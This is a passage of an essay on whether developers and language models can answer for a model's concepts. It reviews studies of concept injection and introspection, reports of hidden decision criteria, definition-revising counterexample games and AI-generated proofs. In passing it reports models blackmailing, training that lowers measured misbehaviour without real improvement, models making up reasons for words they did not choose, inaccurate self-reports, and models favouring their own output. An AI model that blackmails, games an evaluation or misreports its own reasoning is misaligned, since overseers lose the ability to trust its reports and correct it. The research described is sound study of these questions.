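But the list may leave out something important. If it contains only "has fins" and "lives in water", a whale and a tuna both get (1, 1), and nothing later in the network can separate them, however clear the photographs are. Shani warns that fixing concepts too early can erase distinctions that a model would otherwise learn. Changing the architecture is also more invasive than changing the objective, and using concepts to guide text generation slows it down. Shani doesn't quantify these drawbacks, and researchers have no shared benchmark for comparing the designs.

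Shani gives weak evidence that much of a model's conceptual structure is peculiar to that model. Shani cites the finding that autoencoders with different random seeds recover different features, but the researchers fitted those autoencoders to the same model, so the differences can't show how one model's concepts differ from another's. A better argument for designed concepts is that their designers can defend each one and correct it if someone objects. The designers still need to check that the unit they have named "breathes air" responds to breathing and not, for example, to an animal's size.

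### The assumptions behind a design

Someone also has to decide whose concepts to include. Stanford's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* describes a 2025 study by Nava Haghighi and colleagues, who argued that developers should examine their assumptions about what exists as well as their values. Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got one with a trunk and branches but no roots. When she added that she was from Iran, ChatGPT drew a desert and stereotypical patterns. Roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

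The researchers also asked four chatbots of the time 14 questions. When asked what a human is, some chatbots acknowledged that cultures disagree, but they all defined a human as a biological individual. Bard, Google's chatbot, described humans as "interconnected beings" only after a prompt about non-Western philosophies. The chatbots also divided Western thought into detailed schools while grouping other traditions under broad headings such as "African ontologies".

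Haghighi and colleagues concluded that the architectures of these systems had no way to bring out alternative views. But in their own examples, a suitable prompt produced both the roots and the interconnected humans, so the systems could produce alternatives but didn't by default. Pictures of trees without roots are also weak evidence of a philosophical assumption, since roots are usually underground, and the chatbots are several generations old.

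The study's strongest example is importance, a category that developers deliberately wrote into software. Generative Agents, an experimental simulation with 25 characters, ranked each character's memories by relevance, recency and importance, and the developers left a language model to score how important each memory was. The model scored eating breakfast alone low and a romantic breakup high. Evaluators rated the simulated characters as more believably human than human actors, so the test probably relied on too narrow an idea of human behaviour.

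### What developers can answer for

Developers can understand an objection to one of a model's categories and can often act on it by retraining the model or restricting its use. They may be unable to defend the category, because nobody had a reason for it, but people can still ask them about the decisions that produced it.

Suppose a customs office uses a language model to classify imports, and an importer has to pay the duty on fish because the model classified a shipment of jellyfish as fish. The developer can say why she chose the tokenizer, whether she tested the model on animals with misleading names, and what she will do about the mistake, even though she can't say why jellyfish should count as fish. She could have known that spelling can mislead a model without foreseeing this particular error. Similarly, now that Kutasov and colleagues have published their results, a developer who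 provides safety training only for conversations can't reasonably claim to be surprised if the model behaves differently when it uses tools.

Some categories would escape a careful search. Crosscoders miss part of what a model does, and new features can form while the model's scores stay flat. It would be unreasonable to blame developers for every category they miss, but they can be expected to look for harmful ones and respond when other people find them. They need tests they haven't used in training to do this. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases close to a test could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without making the model much better in general. Developers who train this way and then rely on the test have weaker evidence for answering critics.

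Responsibility also depends on who could have acted differently. A company that fine-tunes another company's model inherits most of its features and may know little about the original data. The original developer is responsible for the data and the tokenizer, and the company that fine-tuned the model for using it to classify imports, but novelists who wrote about rogue AIs are responsible for neither decision.

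A developer who learns of an unforeseen category, considers the alternatives and decides to keep it has chosen that category. For example, if she decides to let the model keep counting jellyfish as fish, she owes the importer a reason.

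## Whether a model can report, criticise and repair its concepts

The importer who paid duty on jellyfish as if they were fish could raise the objection with the model instead of the developer. To answer for its category as Sellars and Brandom expect speakers to, the model would have to report how it actually sorted the animals, recognise a good criticism, and repair or replace the category. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, mostly in simpler cases than the importer's.

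### Noticing an injected concept

Language models learn from countless descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so they can produce a convincing report without examining anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by changing a model's internal state himself and then asking the model about it. He called the method concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activation at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

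v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

He then multiplied this pattern by a strength s and added it to the model's activations while the model processed a different prompt:

h′ = h + s·v

The second prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The text did not mention bread.

With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before using the injected word, because otherwise it could have found out by reading its own output. Injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing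 anything before adding, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another test, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, using a word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it was processing the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect, so the model was evidently drawing on its earlier activations. But it also made up a plausible reason why "bread" had come to mind, although Lindsey had chosen the word.

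Lindsey also tested whether models could control their internal states deliberately. He asked them to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model's activations matched the pattern for the word more closely when it was told to think about the word, though most models showed some match even when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A model could have this control over when a concept is active without being able to change what it counts as an aquarium.

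### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Noticing an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

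Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it will sometimes give the right name anyway. Correct naming became much rarer when they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, which supports this explanation. Putting the concept word into an earlier turn of the conversation helped naming more than detection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of the circuits involved in Gemma 3 27B, also found that detection and naming relied on largely separate parts of the network.

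Injections can also make a model agree with strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real detection question more often than to either of these, so this tendency to agree doesn't explain all of the detection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what models detect in Lindsey's design, where "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. The models couldn't reliably tell the kinds of interference apart, even when each had its own answer option. Singh and colleagues compare this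 to a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity passes a threshold, which could be right every time without monitoring anything.

Singh and colleagues found another problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that had access only to the input did as well as the models, so the task didn't require knowledge of the activations. They conclude only that the evidence doesn't show introspection in a strong sense, in which a model represents facts about its own representations, and they don't claim that models lack introspection.

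Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, answered part of this criticism with a more demanding task. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model which word it was. Three open models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, so an odd word in the prompt wasn't enough. They traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads influence which position it picks. They count detecting an anomaly as a kind of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal state and doesn't merely put that state into words.

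Locating an injection may not take much insight, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in this way at different stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B. Early in training, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. An injection apparently leaves a trace that persists even through an untrained network, so a model that can report this trace may still have no access to subtler facts about its processing. The early results also show that a model can contain information long before it can report it.

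Developers also affect these reports. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes the later ability to tell the difference to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But chat training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction linked to refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's statement that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

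### Reporting the criteria behind a decision

These experiments concern whether a concept is active or where something changed, but the importer wants to know which features of a jellyfish made the model call it a fish.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to this question by training models to make choices by hidden criteria. In one case, the model had to choose between washing machines for Gregor Samsa, the man in Kafka's story who turns into an insect. Each machine had five attributes, including noise and price, and the right choice was the machine with the higher score:

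U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Each x is an attribute scaled from 0 to 1, and each p is a randomly chosen weight. The training examples showed which machine Samsa preferred but not the weights. The researchers then used the model's choices to estimate the weights it was applying and, in separate conversations, asked it what the weights were.

For a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 100 such characters, the results after 1,000 and 3,000 training steps were:

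| Training steps | Correlation between its choices and the intended weights | Correlation between its choices and its stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model chose well but could not report the criteria it used. Its reports later became accurate without any training in reporting. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and for two of them the reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

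Inaccurate reports of this kind can be hard to detect. Suppose a customs model scores an animal 0.9 for living in water and 0.1 for having gills, and classifies anything above 0.5 as a fish, but its report to an inspector swaps the two weights. A tuna scores 1 and a cow scores 0 with either set of weights, so an inspector who tested only those two would believe the report. Testing a whale or a jellyfish would reveal the error, because each scores 0.9 with the actual weights and 0.1 with the reported ones.

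A report can also be accurate by luck, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for a common cause of models' choices and reports. They studied 32 pairs of models, measuring how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences, but only one reported them accurately. Choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts in the accurate models (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the others). Accurate models also stored the preferences in earlier layers, perhaps because the parts of the network that put information into words could then use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-weight model, its reports became markedly more accurate.

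This is the best evidence so far that a model's stated criteria can have the same source as its decisions. Singh and colleagues note that reports in an earlier version of the experiment might come from stored knowledge about the model's preferences, not from monitoring its choices as it makes them. That might be enough for accountability, since people also often state a standing policy without watching themselves apply it. The more serious limitation is that five numerical weights are much simpler than most categories, and researchers could check the reports only because they could recover those weights from the model's choices.

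### Attacking and mending definitions

Philosophers have long tested definitions with counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means repaying debts, and Socrates asks whether it would be just to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models test definitions this way for ten nouns, such as "friend" and "weed", and ten verbs, such as "lie" and "forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated.

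Some chains ran for 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash taking turns at random. In others, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. The models could read all the earlier rounds in half of the chains and only the current definition in the other half.

The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus objected that a stressed professional poker player isn't having fun but is still playing a game, and all five human judges accepted this. After a revision, Opus proposed children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample, but four of the five judges rejected it because they didn't think that was a game.

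Over 50 rounds, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus 4.5 graded them. Their accuracy scores rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their conciseness scores fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples it graded as valid dropped from 48% to 9%. Access to the earlier rounds made little difference. The definitions also gained and lost some requirements. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, was added or removed about four times per Opus chain.

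Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains. They did not judge the definitions. On average they accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60% of them. In 96 of the 108 cases where a judge and Opus disagreed, the judge had rejected the counterexample. The judges often disagreed with each other too, but their majority vote matched Opus's verdict 68% of the time. So Opus could tell better counterexamples from worse ones to some extent, but it accepted too many.

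This probably explains much of the failure to improve. The model that revised a definition had instructions to accommodate the counterexample, so it couldn't reply that the counterexample was mistaken. If most objections are bad and every one leads to a change, the definition will collect unnecessary exceptions. Ben's argument about gills gave Ana a good reason to stop calling a whale a fish, but she could have rejected a bad argument. The experiment leaves out the ability to reject bad objections, which is part of accountability, and doesn't compare the models with people playing the same game. Stronger models have also come out since. Even so, an importer would find a definition of "fish" harder to dispute after 50 rounds of this than the original.

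### Whether a new definition changes the category in use

A model can recognise the poker player as a counterexample only if it classifies poker as a game when the definition in its prompt implies that poker isn't one. Its classification therefore doesn't simply follow the stated definition, and the definition is corrected rather than the classification. Philosophers test definitions against their intuitions about cases in the same way.

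In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the improved definition of games existed only as text passed from one copy of the model to the next, so a new conversation would begin with the old category. Someone could paste the new definition into the prompt, but the old meaning might still interfere, as it did when Wang redefined "doctor".

Further training can link what a model says to what it does. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, training a model only on choices eventually changed what it reported. For the importer, the effect of statements on choices matters more, because an agreed correction starts as a statement and has to affect later decisions. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training on documents and stories, which is encouraging. But the early version of Qwen3-32B chose well while stating the wrong criteria, so learning one doesn't guarantee learning the other.

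A more direct test would be to let a model revise its definition of "fish" in response to objections, train it only on the new definition, and then give it animals the definition doesn't mention. A model whose category has changed should sort those animals differently than before, while one that has only learned to repeat the new definition will sort them the same way.

### New concepts or old ones recombined

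Sometimes people replace a category that can't be repaired, as happened in mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then worked out which equations have such solutions by studying the symmetries among their roots, and his work gave other people new concepts to use. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Galois's framework transformed algebra, while mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof.

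AI's mathematical results in 2026 let us ask which of the two it resembles. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list some of them: the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and hundreds more solutions in October. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, the proof is 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean, and no person has read it through. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that it was correct.

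De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. A proof should contain ideas that people can grasp, share and build on, and they think these AI proofs lack such ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

That complaint is reasonable about the present form of the proof, but it doesn't show that the proof contains no new ideas. Lean requires every definition and step to be explicit, so any new concept the argument depends on must be in the code, either under a name or written out in full each time. The proof's length also doesn't show that its reasoning is foreign to people. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge made no attempt to keep the proof short and expects most of it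 to turn out to be unnecessary. Once mathematicians have shortened it, they may find a Galois-like idea, or a very long combination of familiar methods.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), calls part of this work canonicalization, which means finding the right proof of a result after the first one. He thinks AI is already strong at generating proofs and quickly improving at checking them, but that explaining, publishing and canonicalizing them still need sustained human involvement. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that these stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics once someone has stated it, not where its ideas came from. The two points are compatible, since a useful definition may occur to someone during the search for a proof or only years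 later, when somebody tidies up the proof.

Outside mathematics, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds them to the same standards as people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which resembles Opus's generous assessment of its own counterexamples.

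Models seem to be much better at reaching a goal inside an existing framework than at finding a new one. They can settle problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, yet they reuse ideas when they plan research. The Riemann hypothesis came with a precise statement in concepts that people had already worked out, and Lean could confirm when a proof was complete. A model planning research has no given statement to prove, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking.

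That conclusion should be tentative, because Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and most human researchers also reuse existing ideas most of the time. The models are also improving quickly. The leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. AlphaZero had already found chess concepts that were new to grandmasters, though people had to extract them from the network. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose "insightful definitions" as well as proofs.

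If a model does introduce such a definition, records of its work could help show whether the model chose it. Suppose the model tried one definition, found that a later step failed, compared two replacements and kept the one that also simplified another part of the proof. That would be a choice in the full sense, as long as the recorded reason guided the search. Researchers might check this with a comparison like the one Atkinson and colleagues made between choosing and reporting.
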